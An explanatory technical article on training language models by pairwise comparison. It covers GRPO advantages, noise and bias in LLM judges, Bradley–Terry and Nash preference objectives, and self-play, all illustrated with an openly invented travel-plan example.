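# Training language models on open-ended tasks by pairwise comparison: preference-based policy optimisation and arena-style reinforcement learning

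## Background: training a language model from rewards and from comparisons

Preference-based policy optimisation is a family of methods for training language models on tasks where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. Typical tasks are planning a trip, writing a research report and telling a story. The model writes several answers to the same request, a judge (usually another language model) compares them two at a time, and training makes the winning answers more likely. Practitioners call the method arena-style reinforcement learning when it compares many answers in something like a tournament.

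These methods come late in a model's training. A developer first trains the model on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), then fine-tunes it on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Pairwise training changes the scoring step but keeps most of the rest of the process.

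### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, the language model is called a policy and written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The model writes one token at a time, so this probability is the product of the token probabilities. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy, including any reasoning and tool calls. A reward $r(x,y)$ is a number assigned to the whole rollout, and training adjusts the parameters to maximise the expected reward.

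Nobody can differentiate a judge's opinion of a travel plan with respect to the model's parameters. The policy gradient avoids the problem by differentiating the probability of the rollout instead:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward and $b(x)$ is the baseline. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes rollout $y$ more likely. The factor in front of it, the advantage, determines whether to move along this direction or against it, and how far.

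Subtracting a well-chosen baseline from the rewards makes the gradient estimate less noisy. Suppose a user asks for a four-day rail trip on a fixed budget, and the policy samples four rollouts, A, B, C and D, with rewards of 0.87, 0.86, 0.85 and 0.84. Without a baseline, all four advantages are positive and nearly equal, so the training step raises the probability of every rollout, D almost as much as A. Over very many steps these increases largely cancel and the small difference between A and D remains, but any single step is mostly noise. Subtracting the group's mean of 0.855 gives A an advantage of +0.015 and D an advantage of −0.015, so the update makes A more likely and D less likely. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye et al., 2026) explains that the term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own rollouts, so a baseline that depends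 only on the prompt doesn't change the expected gradient.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm of the early 2020s, gets its baseline from a critic, a second network of about the same size as the policy that learns to predict the reward. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed the critic. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ rollouts for each prompt and computes the advantage of rollout $i$ from the group alone:

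$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

They used groups of 64 on mathematics questions, and accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. GRPO can safely include a rollout's own reward in the group mean, although this seems to break the rule about baselines, because using the mean of the other $G-1$ rollouts would change the result only by a constant factor, which the learning rate absorbs. Zhou and colleagues also show that the resulting gradient is an average over pairs of rollouts, which statisticians call a U-statistic.

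Dividing by the standard deviation has larger consequences. For the four travel plans, the standard deviation is about 0.011 and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 would give the same advantages. GRPO therefore updates as strongly on a group of answers with nearly equal rewards as on a group that ranges from excellent to useless. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes this as a bias towards prompts with little variation in reward, and notes that a variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division. Whether the amplification helps depends on whether gaps of a hundredth reflect quality or only the judge's inconsistency. When noise is much larger than the gaps, researchers call this discriminative collapse.

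Two restraints keep the updates small. Developers commonly take between one and four gradient steps on each batch of rollouts, and after the first step the policy is no longer the one that produced them. PPO and GRPO track the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$ between the new and the old probability of each token and maximise

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

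With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, the incentive to raise a token's probability disappears once the token is 1.2 times as likely as before. With a negative advantage, the pressure to lower it stops at 0.8 times. (Shao and colleagues took a single step per batch, so in their run the clip had nothing to do.)

The other restraint, which acts over the whole run, is a penalty $\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ that the developer subtracts from the objective. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own rollouts. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows when the policy favours text that the reference model would rarely write. The penalty is used because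 training a policy too far on an imperfect reward can make it produce repeated phrases, sudden changes of language or confident nonsense. Shao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04. According to Lambert, the penalty is still normal in training on human preferences, but many projects that train reasoning models have switched it off.

Lambert also derives the optimal policy under the penalised objective, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither this policy nor the GRPO advantage. Both depend only on how rewards differ between answers to the same prompt. A comparison gives information about this difference, although a verdict of "better" does not give its size.

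### Where the reward comes from

A program can reward a model's answer to a mathematics problem by comparing it with a known solution, and can reward code by running tests. Researchers call training on such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it produced much of the progress in reasoning models from 2024 on. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mainly on checkable problems, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes a second round of reinforcement learning, meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful, for which the company used reward models of human preference.

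Planning a trip is an open-ended task. A program can add up the fares and check the opening hours, but many different plans will pass those checks. These plans make different trade-offs, which *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes in terms of the soundness of the reasoning, the fit with the traveller's personal constraints and the practical usefulness of the result. For such tasks developers use a judge, a language model that receives the request, one or more answers, and instructions for evaluating them. The judge either gives a single rollout a pointwise score or compares two rollouts and decides which is better. The prompt from MT-Bench, an early benchmark for chat models, asks for a short explanation followed by "A", "B" or a tie. To guard against errors in judging, it also tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants.

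Price is a large part of the appeal of using a language model's preferences instead of a human's. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs a dollar or more and one from a strong language model costs less than a cent, and a training run needs verdicts on every batch of rollouts. His rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while data from models has low noise and high bias. The difference matters because averaging repeated verdicts reduces noise but does not remove a bias they share.

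Many developers also give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria that is often specific to the prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its ten criteria include a hard rule that the answer contain exactly five artefacts and a softer principle that the language be engaging and stimulate curiosity. A few lines of code could nearly check the rule, but judging the principle still takes taste, so a rubric reduces the judge's discretion without removing it.

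### From human comparisons to judges in the training loop

Researchers first used comparisons in deep reinforcement learning to save human effort. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by showing people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asking which they preferred. People found comparing easier than scoring in some domains and took three to five seconds per choice. Their choices covered less than one per cent of what the agents did, so the researchers fitted a reward model, a network that learns from the comparisons and then scores everything else. From 2019, laboratories applied the method to language models, beginning with tasks such as summarisation. For InstructGPT (2022), whose training method ChatGPT largely followed, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to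 fit the reward model, with people ranking four to nine answers to each, and about 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

The formula that turns comparisons into scores dates from 1952 and carries the names of Bradley and Terry. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength $r$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

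where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal strengths give a probability of 0.5, a gap of one gives 0.73 and a gap of two gives 0.88. Elo ratings in chess work in an analogous way. To fit a reward model, the developer minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the recorded comparisons. Since only differences enter, a score of 3 means nothing by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly recommends testing a reward model on pairs held out from its training instead of reading its raw score as a measure of value. The formula also cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

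In the InstructGPT recipe, people compare answers before reinforcement learning starts, and a reward model trained on those comparisons then gives each rollout a single score. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a language model instead of a person chose which of two answers better fitted a written principle, but its choices were still used to train a reward model. From late 2024, developers increasingly had a judge score rollouts directly against a rubric during training. Later methods also compared outputs during training. Zhang and colleagues describe two forerunners of their own method: Writing-Zero, which compares each piece of writing with a randomly chosen reference and marks it as better or worse, and Pref-GRPO, which compares every pair in a group of generated images and rewards each image by its share of wins. ArenaRL, released in January 2026, applies the idea to agents that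 use tools over many steps, and arranges the comparisons as a tournament to limit their number.

### Four travel plans

The four rollouts for the rail trip are the worked example throughout, and their figures are invented. A "true" pointwise score is the average score the judge would give over a great many readings. The middle columns give the probability that the judge prefers the rollout in the row to the one named at the top of the column.

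| Rollout | True pointwise score | over A | over B | over C | over D | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | – | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.767 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.30 | – | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.567 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.35 | – | 0.65 | 0.417 |
| D | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | – | 0.250 |

The scores and win rates rank the rollouts in the same order. The scores span 0.03 and the win rates about 0.52, but the wider range is not an advantage in itself. Multiplying every score by seventeen would give about the same range, and GRPO removes such differences in scale when it divides by the standard deviation. The size of the gaps matters only relative to the noise in each kind of judgement. The win rates average 0.5 because the rollouts are compared only with each other. The preferences contain no cycles, but they don't exactly fit the Bradley–Terry formula. If A beats B with probability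 0.70 and B beats C with probability 0.65, the formula implies that A beats C with probability 0.81, but the table gives 0.75.

The case for training on comparisons rests on five premises:

1. Absolute scores stop separating answers once the answers become similar. As a policy improves, its rollouts bunch together, until the gaps between their scores are no larger than the judge's own inconsistency.
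2. Judges compare better than they score. A judge that sees plans A and B side by side picks the better one more reliably than two separate scores would.
3. Many comparisons give a less noisy training signal. A rollout that meets several opponents gets a result that depends less on any one verdict.
4. A few well-chosen comparisons can stand in for all of them. Four rollouts form 6 pairs, but 64 rollouts form 2,016, and each pair costs at least one call to the judge.
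5. The measured gains are real improvements and not the judge's taste. Without this premise, the other four would show only that comparisons are an efficient way to satisfy the judge.

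## Why comparing two answers can work better than scoring each one

Comparing answers can work better partly because pointwise scores are noisy. A judge rarely gives the same answer the same score twice, because it samples its text at random and small changes in its reasoning affect the score. This judge noise matters little while a policy's rollouts range from poor to excellent, but once the rollouts become similar, the noise is larger than the differences in quality between them. Zhang and colleagues call this state discriminative collapse.

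### How noise takes over a group of scores

The true scores of the four travel plans (0.87, 0.86, 0.85 and 0.84) have a variance of 0.000125. Suppose that every reading by the judge adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, which is modest on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of the variance in the observed scores that reflects quality is then

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{quality}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{quality}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}=\frac{0.000125}{0.000125+0.0009}\approx 0.12,$$

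or about an eighth. Neighbouring plans differ by 0.01, while the noise in the difference between two scores is $0.03\sqrt{2}\approx 0.042$. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the judge puts neighbours in the right order with probability $\Phi(0.01/0.042)\approx 0.59$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A coin would manage 0.50. Even the best and the worst plan come out in the right order only 76 per cent of the time.

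GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose the judge gives A, B, C and D scores of 0.84, 0.88, 0.89 and 0.83. The advantages are −0.78, +0.78, +1.18 and −1.18, so the update makes the best plan, A, less likely and gives the biggest boost to the third-best, C. Noise of this size typically shifts each advantage by about 0.9 in this group, where the true scores are close together, but would shift it by less than 0.1 if the true scores were 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.

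Random errors cancel out over many groups. Plan A's advantage still averages about +0.5, compared with +1.34 under a noiseless judge, so this noise slows learning but doesn't push it in the wrong direction. A consistent error is more dangerous because the division also magnifies it, and it never cancels out.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the collapse in a real training run. They took the rollouts for one query and scored each once to measure the spread within the group. They then scored every rollout repeatedly to measure the noise, and found that the two were of comparable size. The spread in single scores already includes the noise, so if the two are equal, hardly any of the spread can come from differences in quality. But one query is weak evidence that the collapse is common.

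Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, tracked the spread of scores over a longer stretch of training, in which they trained an image-editing model separately with two pointwise judges. After 300 steps, the standard deviation of scores within a group had fallen by 50.5 per cent under EditScore, a judge with 72 billion parameters, and by 14.9 per cent under their own 9-billion-parameter judge. So scores bunch together as a policy improves, but how fast depends on the judge. The two runs ended at nearly the same quality (4.51 and 4.52 on the ImgEdit benchmark), which suggests that the spread can halve without visible harm. Without a measurement of repeat-scoring noise, we can't tell how much of the remaining spread was signal in either run.

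### The illusory advantage

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about image generation in *Pref-GRPO*. When a judge gives similar images nearly identical scores, GRPO magnifies the tiny gaps between the scores, because dividing by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$ puts a factor of $1/\sigma_r$ into the gradient. They call this "illusory advantage".

The factor keeps the updates at full size even when there is little real difference left to learn from, though they don't explode, because the gaps shrink along with $\sigma_r$. If a judge scores darker pictures slightly higher, that bias can decide the order in a group whose scores are close, and so determine the direction of the whole update. Wang and colleagues saw this kind of drift with two pointwise judges. With UnifiedReward, scores kept rising while the images turned unnaturally dark. With HPSv2, the images became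 oversaturated from about step 160. HPSv2 also had the smaller spread within groups, which fits the explanation, although two judges are too few to establish it.

Their remedy is to reward each image by its win rate against the others in its group. They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with groups of eight. On their own benchmark of 600 prompts, which Gemini 2.5 Pro scores, the model's score rose from 61.3 to 69.5, compared with 63.6 when they trained it with the best pointwise judge. Most of the dark and oversaturated images also disappeared.

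Wang and colleagues credit part of the gain to the wider spread of win rates, but GRPO divides by that spread, which cancels it. An ablation better shows where the gain came from. They converted the UnifiedReward scores into win rates by checking which image in each pair had the higher score, then trained on those win rates. This keeps the same judge but discards the size of the gaps between scores. The benchmark result was 64.3, so the conversion accounts for 0.7 of the 5.8 points between pointwise scoring and the full method. It also noticeably reduced the drift towards dark images, perhaps because a single image with an extreme score can no longer dominate its group. But it cannot correct a wrong ranking. In the noisy reading of the travel plans above, plan A comes third on score, and its advantage is still negative after conversion.

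The other 5.1 points came with the switch to UnifiedReward-Think, a judge that sees both images. It is a different model from the one that gave the scores, so the gain may come from comparing, from a better judge, or from both. Comparing also made judging slower, at 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 for groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of 5 for groups of sixteen.

In another run, Wang and colleagues reversed each verdict with a probability of 10 per cent, and the result fell only to 67.9. Pairwise training evidently tolerates a fair number of random mistakes. But random reversals do not favour any kind of image, so the test does not show how well it tolerates mistakes that consistently favour one kind.

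### Do judges compare better than they score?

The weakness of pointwise scores justifies using comparisons only if comparisons work better. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) posed this as a statistical question, years before language models served as judges. A verdict on which of two answers is better carries at most one bit of information, while a pair of scores also shows how far apart the answers are. Comparing works better when the verdicts are accurate enough to make up for that lost information.

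In the travel example, the judge's verdicts are right 72.5 per cent of the time on average over the six pairs. Single scores with noise of 0.03 put the same pairs in the right order 65 per cent of the time. Averaging two scores per plan would raise this to about 70 per cent, and averaging three to about 74. The comparisons therefore win, but a developer could make up the difference with one or two extra readings of each plan. That means eight to twelve calls to the judge against six for the comparisons, or twelve if the judge sees each pair in both orders. (Pooling each plan's verdicts against several opponents would help the comparisons further.)

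*The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) reports similarly close results when recovering hidden scores from a fixed budget of ratings, comparisons or both. The three curves nearly coincide. Comparisons alone do slightly better, though in one setting a mixture beats either format. These results give no strong statistical reason to prefer one format, so the choice depends on how accurate a given judge is with each.

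Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, tested this using the same judge for both methods. They trained a model to answer questions about images, and used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to reward good reasoning among rollouts whose final answers were correct. The judge either scored each rollout separately or ranked all the correct ones in a single pass. To measure stability, they sampled 500 prompts with 8 rollouts each and assigned the rewards four times. The average variance of a rollout's reward across the repeats was 0.026 with separate scores and 0.016 with joint ranking.

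Both kinds of reward span a range of one, so the figures are comparable. Some of the fall may be mechanical, because the ranking reward is zero whenever all the correct rollouts tie or fewer than two are correct, and a constant reward has no variance. A stable reward can also be inaccurate. The training results are more persuasive. Jia and colleagues counted an answer as reliable if it was correct and the reasoning supported it. Training with separate scoring raised the share of reliable answers from about 47 per cent to 52.3 per cent, and training with joint ranking raised it to 54.7 per cent. Joint ranking's advantage is modest, and ranking a whole set is a different task from judging pairs.

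Benchmark results from Bai and colleagues are mixed. On two collections of generated images, the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-9B chose the image that people preferred in 66.1 and 64.5 per cent of pairs when it compared them directly. When it scored each image separately, its accuracy was 54.6 and 53.5 per cent, with half credit for ties. It gave both images the same score in 41 per cent of pairs in one collection and 57 per cent in the other. On edited images, however, only 51.4 per cent of its comparisons were right.

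*When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026) also finds that the benefit of comparison varies by task. It tested a 2-billion-parameter model on five benchmarks. Scoring candidates separately remained competitive overall, but showing the model the whole set helped on some tasks, such as choosing a tool. In controlled experiments, the model often failed to use the other candidates even after training on examples that required a comparison, so a weak judge may not compare two answers even when it sees them side by side.

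### Verdicts that depend on the order

The simplest check on a pairwise judge is to swap the two answers and ask again. Bai and colleagues did this with pairs of edited images:

| Judge | Correct verdicts, average of both orders | Pairs on which the verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8% | 25.5% |

Qwen3.5-9B contradicted itself on slightly more than half the pairs, which is slightly worse than a judge that tossed a coin each time. The accuracy figures hide this because a judge that picks a different answer when the order is swapped is right in exactly one of the two orders and earns half a point. On the remaining pairs, the two Qwen-VL models were right about 71 per cent of the time and Qwen3.5-9B about 53 per cent.

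Judging each pair in both orders removes much of the position bias. Zhang and colleagues' judge scores both rollouts in each order, and each rollout's two scores are added together. If the first position is worth an extra $b$ points, each rollout receives the bonus once and it cancels. If a judge returns only a verdict, a developer can record a tie when the verdict changes with the order, which loses information but favours neither rollout for its position. Both methods double the number of judge calls. Wang and colleagues' request counts work out to one verdict per pair (28 for a group of eight), so they did not judge pairs in both orders.

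### Verdicts that depend on irrelevant features

Pairwise comparison has a second weakness that swapping the order of the answers does not remove. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) examined whether irrelevant features have more influence on comparisons or on scores. They used four open-weight judges, two with 3 billion parameters and two with 70 billion or more. They ran every comparison in both orders and combined the results, so position bias cannot explain their findings.

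For their main experiment they took answers from MT-Bench, the chat benchmark, and recorded which answer in each pair a judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts alone and even to keep the errors. Finally the judges evaluated the pair again. The figures give the percentage of cases in which the rewritten loser now won:

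| Feature added to the losing answer | Separate scores | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive tone | 9.0 | 35.5 |
| Long-winded, complex wording | 9.3 | 35.2 |
| Flattery and politeness | 9.7 | 34.9 |

Larger judges did not give more stable pairwise verdicts. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters changed its verdict in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for a related model with 3 billion parameters.

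A second experiment by Tripathi and colleagues showed that scores from 1 to 7 can register real faults. This partly answers the objection that such scores are too coarse to reflect a change of tone and would hide real differences in quality for the same reason. The researchers wrote 400 prompts, each with three formatting instructions that a program can check, and told the judges to consider nothing else. When one answer broke some of the instructions, both methods could identify the better answer. When the worse answer also sounded assertive, pairwise accuracy dropped sharply, especially if that answer had broken only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of the scores hardly changed.

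On the same prompts, when both answers followed every instruction, the judges gave them identical scores in 85 to 93 per cent of cases. When they compared the two answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent of cases, even though the prompt offered that option.

These results have limits. Formatting rules suit pointwise scoring unusually well because a judge can check them in one answer without seeing another. A judge can hardly assess the charm of a travel plan that way. Tripathi and colleagues took the verdicts from the probabilities of single tokens, and they leave open whether judges that reason in writing first would do better. All four judges are now old. Even so, the gap between 9 and 35 per cent is wide and appears with every judge they tried.

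### Training a pointwise judge on comparisons

Developers can also use comparisons earlier, to train the judge. The judge learns from pairs but then scores one rollout at a time, so a group of $G$ rollouts needs $G$ calls instead of the $G(G-1)/2$ needed to compare every pair. Classic reward models fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula work this way, and newer versions apply the idea to judges that write a critique before giving a score.

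Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, start from pairs in which people preferred one response to the other. For each pair, the judge reads the chosen response by itself and produces several critiques with scores, typically four, and then does the same for the rejected response. A score $s_i$ for the chosen response earns the reward

$$r_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } s_i > \bar{s}_{\text{rejected}} + \delta \\ -1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

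where $\bar{s}_{\text{rejected}}$ is the average score of the rejected response and $\delta$ is a margin that grows with the strength of the human preference. Scores for the rejected response earn +1 for staying below the chosen average by the same margin. GRPO then trains the judge on these rewards.

The yes-or-no form of the reward was important. When Song and colleagues instead rewarded the judge in proportion to the gap between its scores for the two responses, it kept widening the gap long after it had the order right, and training collapsed. Bai and colleagues had the same problem with their image judge and also solved it with a threshold.

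On two benchmarks of judging ability, Song and colleagues' pointwise judge averaged 77.1 per cent, and a pairwise judge trained on the same data averaged 77.7. The pairwise judge was ahead on one benchmark (84.3 to 79.6) and behind on the other (71.1 to 74.6). A plain Bradley–Terry model reached 71.6. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with the pointwise judge raised its accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro from 47.9 to 54.0 per cent. Averaging four scores per rollout, which took as much computation as using the pairwise judges, raised it to 56.6, overtaking the models trained with the two pairwise judges they tested.

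*PaTaRM* (2025) takes a similar approach. It turns pairwise data into examples of single-answer scoring for a first round of training. Song and colleagues say it mainly addresses the mismatch between learning from pairs and scoring one answer at a time. In their comparison, the two methods perform about equally well. With 8 billion parameters, PaTaRM scores 78.7 against 77.9 on one benchmark and 84.3 against 85.7 on another.

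This near-parity weakens the second premise, because much of what makes pairwise judges good may come from their training data rather than from seeing two answers at once. But Song and colleagues discarded the pairs in which people had found one response only slightly better, because including them made the judge worse. Late in training, a group of rollouts consists largely of such pairs, and no benchmark result here shows that a pointwise judge can match a pairwise one on them.

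### When the second premise holds

Comparing two answers works better than scoring each one when the judge's verdicts are right more often than an ordering based on scores that take the same compute. In the travel example, a single verdict on neighbouring plans has to be right more than 59 per cent of the time, or about 63 per cent if the developer averages two scores per plan. A strong judge that sees the plans in both orders can plausibly do this when they differ in something that matters and is easier to see side by side, such as which of two routes leaves more time in the mountains. Comparison doesn't work better with a judge like Qwen3.5-9B, whose verdicts on edited images are close to chance. It also tends not to work better where the criteria are rules that a judge can check in one answer at a time, or where the answers differ mainly in tone.

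Which case applies can change during a single run. Early on, rollouts differ so much that scoring each one separately is enough. Later they become similar and scores no longer separate them well. Comparisons look most attractive then, but style may be the main remaining difference. If a pointwise judge gives every rollout the same score, the advantages are zero, which does no harm. A pairwise judge that never declares a tie ranks the group anyway, and GRPO uses that ranking like any other. Repeating the judgements won't expose this problem, because a judge can consistently prefer a confident tone. Developers need to test both methods on late-training pairs that people have compared carefully, including pairs they consider equal.

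## What a policy optimises when its reward is winning

A win rate depends on the opponent. Plan B from the rail trip wins 30 per cent of its comparisons with plan A and 75 per cent of those with plan D. A developer who rewards winning therefore has to choose an opponent as well as a judge, and the choice of opponent can change which answers training favours.

### The win-rate objective

The objective is the probability that the policy's answer beats the opponent's, averaged over prompts and over the answers of both:

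$$J(\pi;\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

The opponent $\mu$ is a distribution over answers. If $\mu$ never changes, each answer $y$ has a fixed average win rate $w_\mu(y)$ against it, which works like any other reward. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest $w_\mu$.

The opponent is often a copy of the policy. A policy's win rate against itself is one half whatever its parameters are, so the gradient of that win rate is zero. Developers therefore freeze the copy during each update, so that the gradient treats the opponent as a constant, and refresh the copy afterwards. Each update makes answers that beat the policy's typical answer more likely. But the reward changes as the policy does, and the win rate against the current copy stays at one half, so it doesn't measure progress.

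An opponent can also adapt, by looking for whatever beats the policy. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define the goal of training as

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_\mu J(\pi;\mu).$$

The opponent can always hold the policy to one half by copying it, so one half is the most that any policy can guarantee. A policy that guarantees it is a Nash policy. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that one always exists, as long as the policy may choose its answer at random. (Multiplayer Nash preference optimisation extends the game to several opponents at once.)

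### When rewards and win rates agree

The choice of opponent matters much less if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula. An answer's average win rate is then

$$w_\mu(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big).$$

Since $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, raising $r(y)$ raises every term in the average. An answer with a higher reward therefore has a higher win rate against every opponent, so the same answer has the highest win rate whether the policy trains against a weak model, a strong one or itself.

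This holds for single answers but not for policies that mix several. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers: weak, middling and strong. Their Bradley–Terry strengths are 0, 0.69 and 2.20, so strong beats weak 90 per cent of the time and middling 82 per cent, while middling beats weak 67 per cent. Suppose the policy must give the weak answer twice as often as the strong one. Mixing the two in this proportion earns an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the middling answer. Yet the middling answer beats the mixture 50.5 per cent of the time. The strong answer's large lead raises the average reward, but a win counts the same however large the lead. A strong KL penalty can restrict a policy in a similar way, so maximising reward and maximising wins can favour different policies even when the Bradley–Terry formula fits perfectly.

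### Three meanings of "best"

When preferences don't fit the formula, "the best answer" can mean several things. The Borda winner has the highest average win rate against a stated mix of answers, usually weighted equally. The Condorcet winner beats every rival more than half the time. A Nash policy can be a single answer or a mixture, but if a Condorcet winner exists, the only Nash policy is to always give that answer. Among the four travel plans, A meets all three criteria.

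They come apart in the following example, where a meeting between identical answers counts as one half.

| Answer | over X | over Y | over Z | Against an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.507 |
| Y | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.660 |
| Z | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.333 |

X is the Condorcet winner, but Y has a much higher average win rate because it beats Z almost every time. These preferences contain no cycle, yet they don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, which would require X to beat Z 99 per cent of the time.

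Training converges on Y if the opponent remains an even mix, but on X if the opponent is a copy of the policy, because Z then disappears. Y's lead over X is $0.48\,p_Z-0.01\,(1-p_Z)$, where $p_Z$ is the share of Z among the policy's answers, and this turns negative once Z falls below about 2 per cent. Suppose the policy starts from an even mix and each update multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{w}$ and then rescales. Z drops below 2 per cent after 11 updates, when Y has a share of 64 per cent. The ratio of X to Y then grows by only about 1 per cent per update, so X takes about 78 updates in total to match Y's share and about 370 to reach 95 per cent.

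A KL penalty would keep the policy well short of always choosing X. With an even reference policy and $\beta=0.04$, the Nash policy of the penalised game gives X 56 per cent of the time and Y 44 per cent. X may not deserve to win anyway. A judge that prefers X 51 per cent of the time, whatever the rival, may be unable to assess it, whereas Y is clearly better than Z.

A reward model trained on comparisons ranks answers by the Borda criterion. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward reproduces each answer's average win rate against the distribution that supplied the comparisons. With data from the even mix, the reward model ranks Y first. If the developer collects new comparisons after Z has disappeared and refits the reward model, the reward model ranks X first. The standard recipe therefore also trains a policy to beat an opponent, which is whatever model wrote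 the answers in the dataset.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Sometimes no single answer beats all the others. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, give a simple cause, which they trace to May (1954): choosing whichever option is better on at least two of three features. For example, three travel plans might rank, from best to worst, K, L, M on price; L, M, K on scenery; and M, K, L on comfort. K then beats L, L beats M, and M beats K.

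Suppose a judge follows this rule but gets 30 per cent of its verdicts wrong, so each plan beats the next 70 per cent of the time. Against an even mix of the plans, each wins half its comparisons, so their Borda scores are tied. There is no Condorcet winner, because each plan loses to one of the others more often than not. A policy that always gives K loses to M 70 per cent of the time. The Nash policy gives each plan a third of the time, so every opponent wins half its comparisons against it.

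Training against a frozen copy is not guaranteed to find this mixture. If the policy currently gives K 60 per cent of the time and L and M 20 per cent each, the win rates are 0.50 for K, 0.42 for L and 0.58 for M. M becomes more common, which raises L's win rate, and as L becomes more common, K's win rate rises. With the same update as before, the product of the three probabilities shrinks at every step unless the policy is already the even mix, so the swings widen. In practice, learning may also stop, because once every rollout in a group is the same plan, all the win rates are one half and the advantages are zero.

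### Self-play preference optimisation

Although the policy rotates, its average over time can still approach the Nash policy. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact in a training method called self-play preference optimisation. The method samples several rollouts from the current policy, has a judge compare them, and rewards each rollout with its average win rate over the others. Pref-GRPO later used essentially the same reward for images.

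Training two models against each other to find a Nash policy is expensive and often unstable, but Swamy and colleagues prove that training one is enough. The game is symmetric, so two players that start from the same policy and follow the same learning rule receive the same feedback and remain identical after every update. A developer therefore needs to store only one of them. The learning rule must have "no regret", meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If the total regret after $T$ updates is $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$, the average of the $T$ policies is within $2\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$ of a Nash policy.

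They also prove that convergence is faster when one option clearly beats the rest. The simple form of this result assumes that the winner's margin over each rival is larger than any margin among the rivals. The X, Y and Z example is far from meeting this condition, because X wins only narrowly while Y beats Z by a wide margin.

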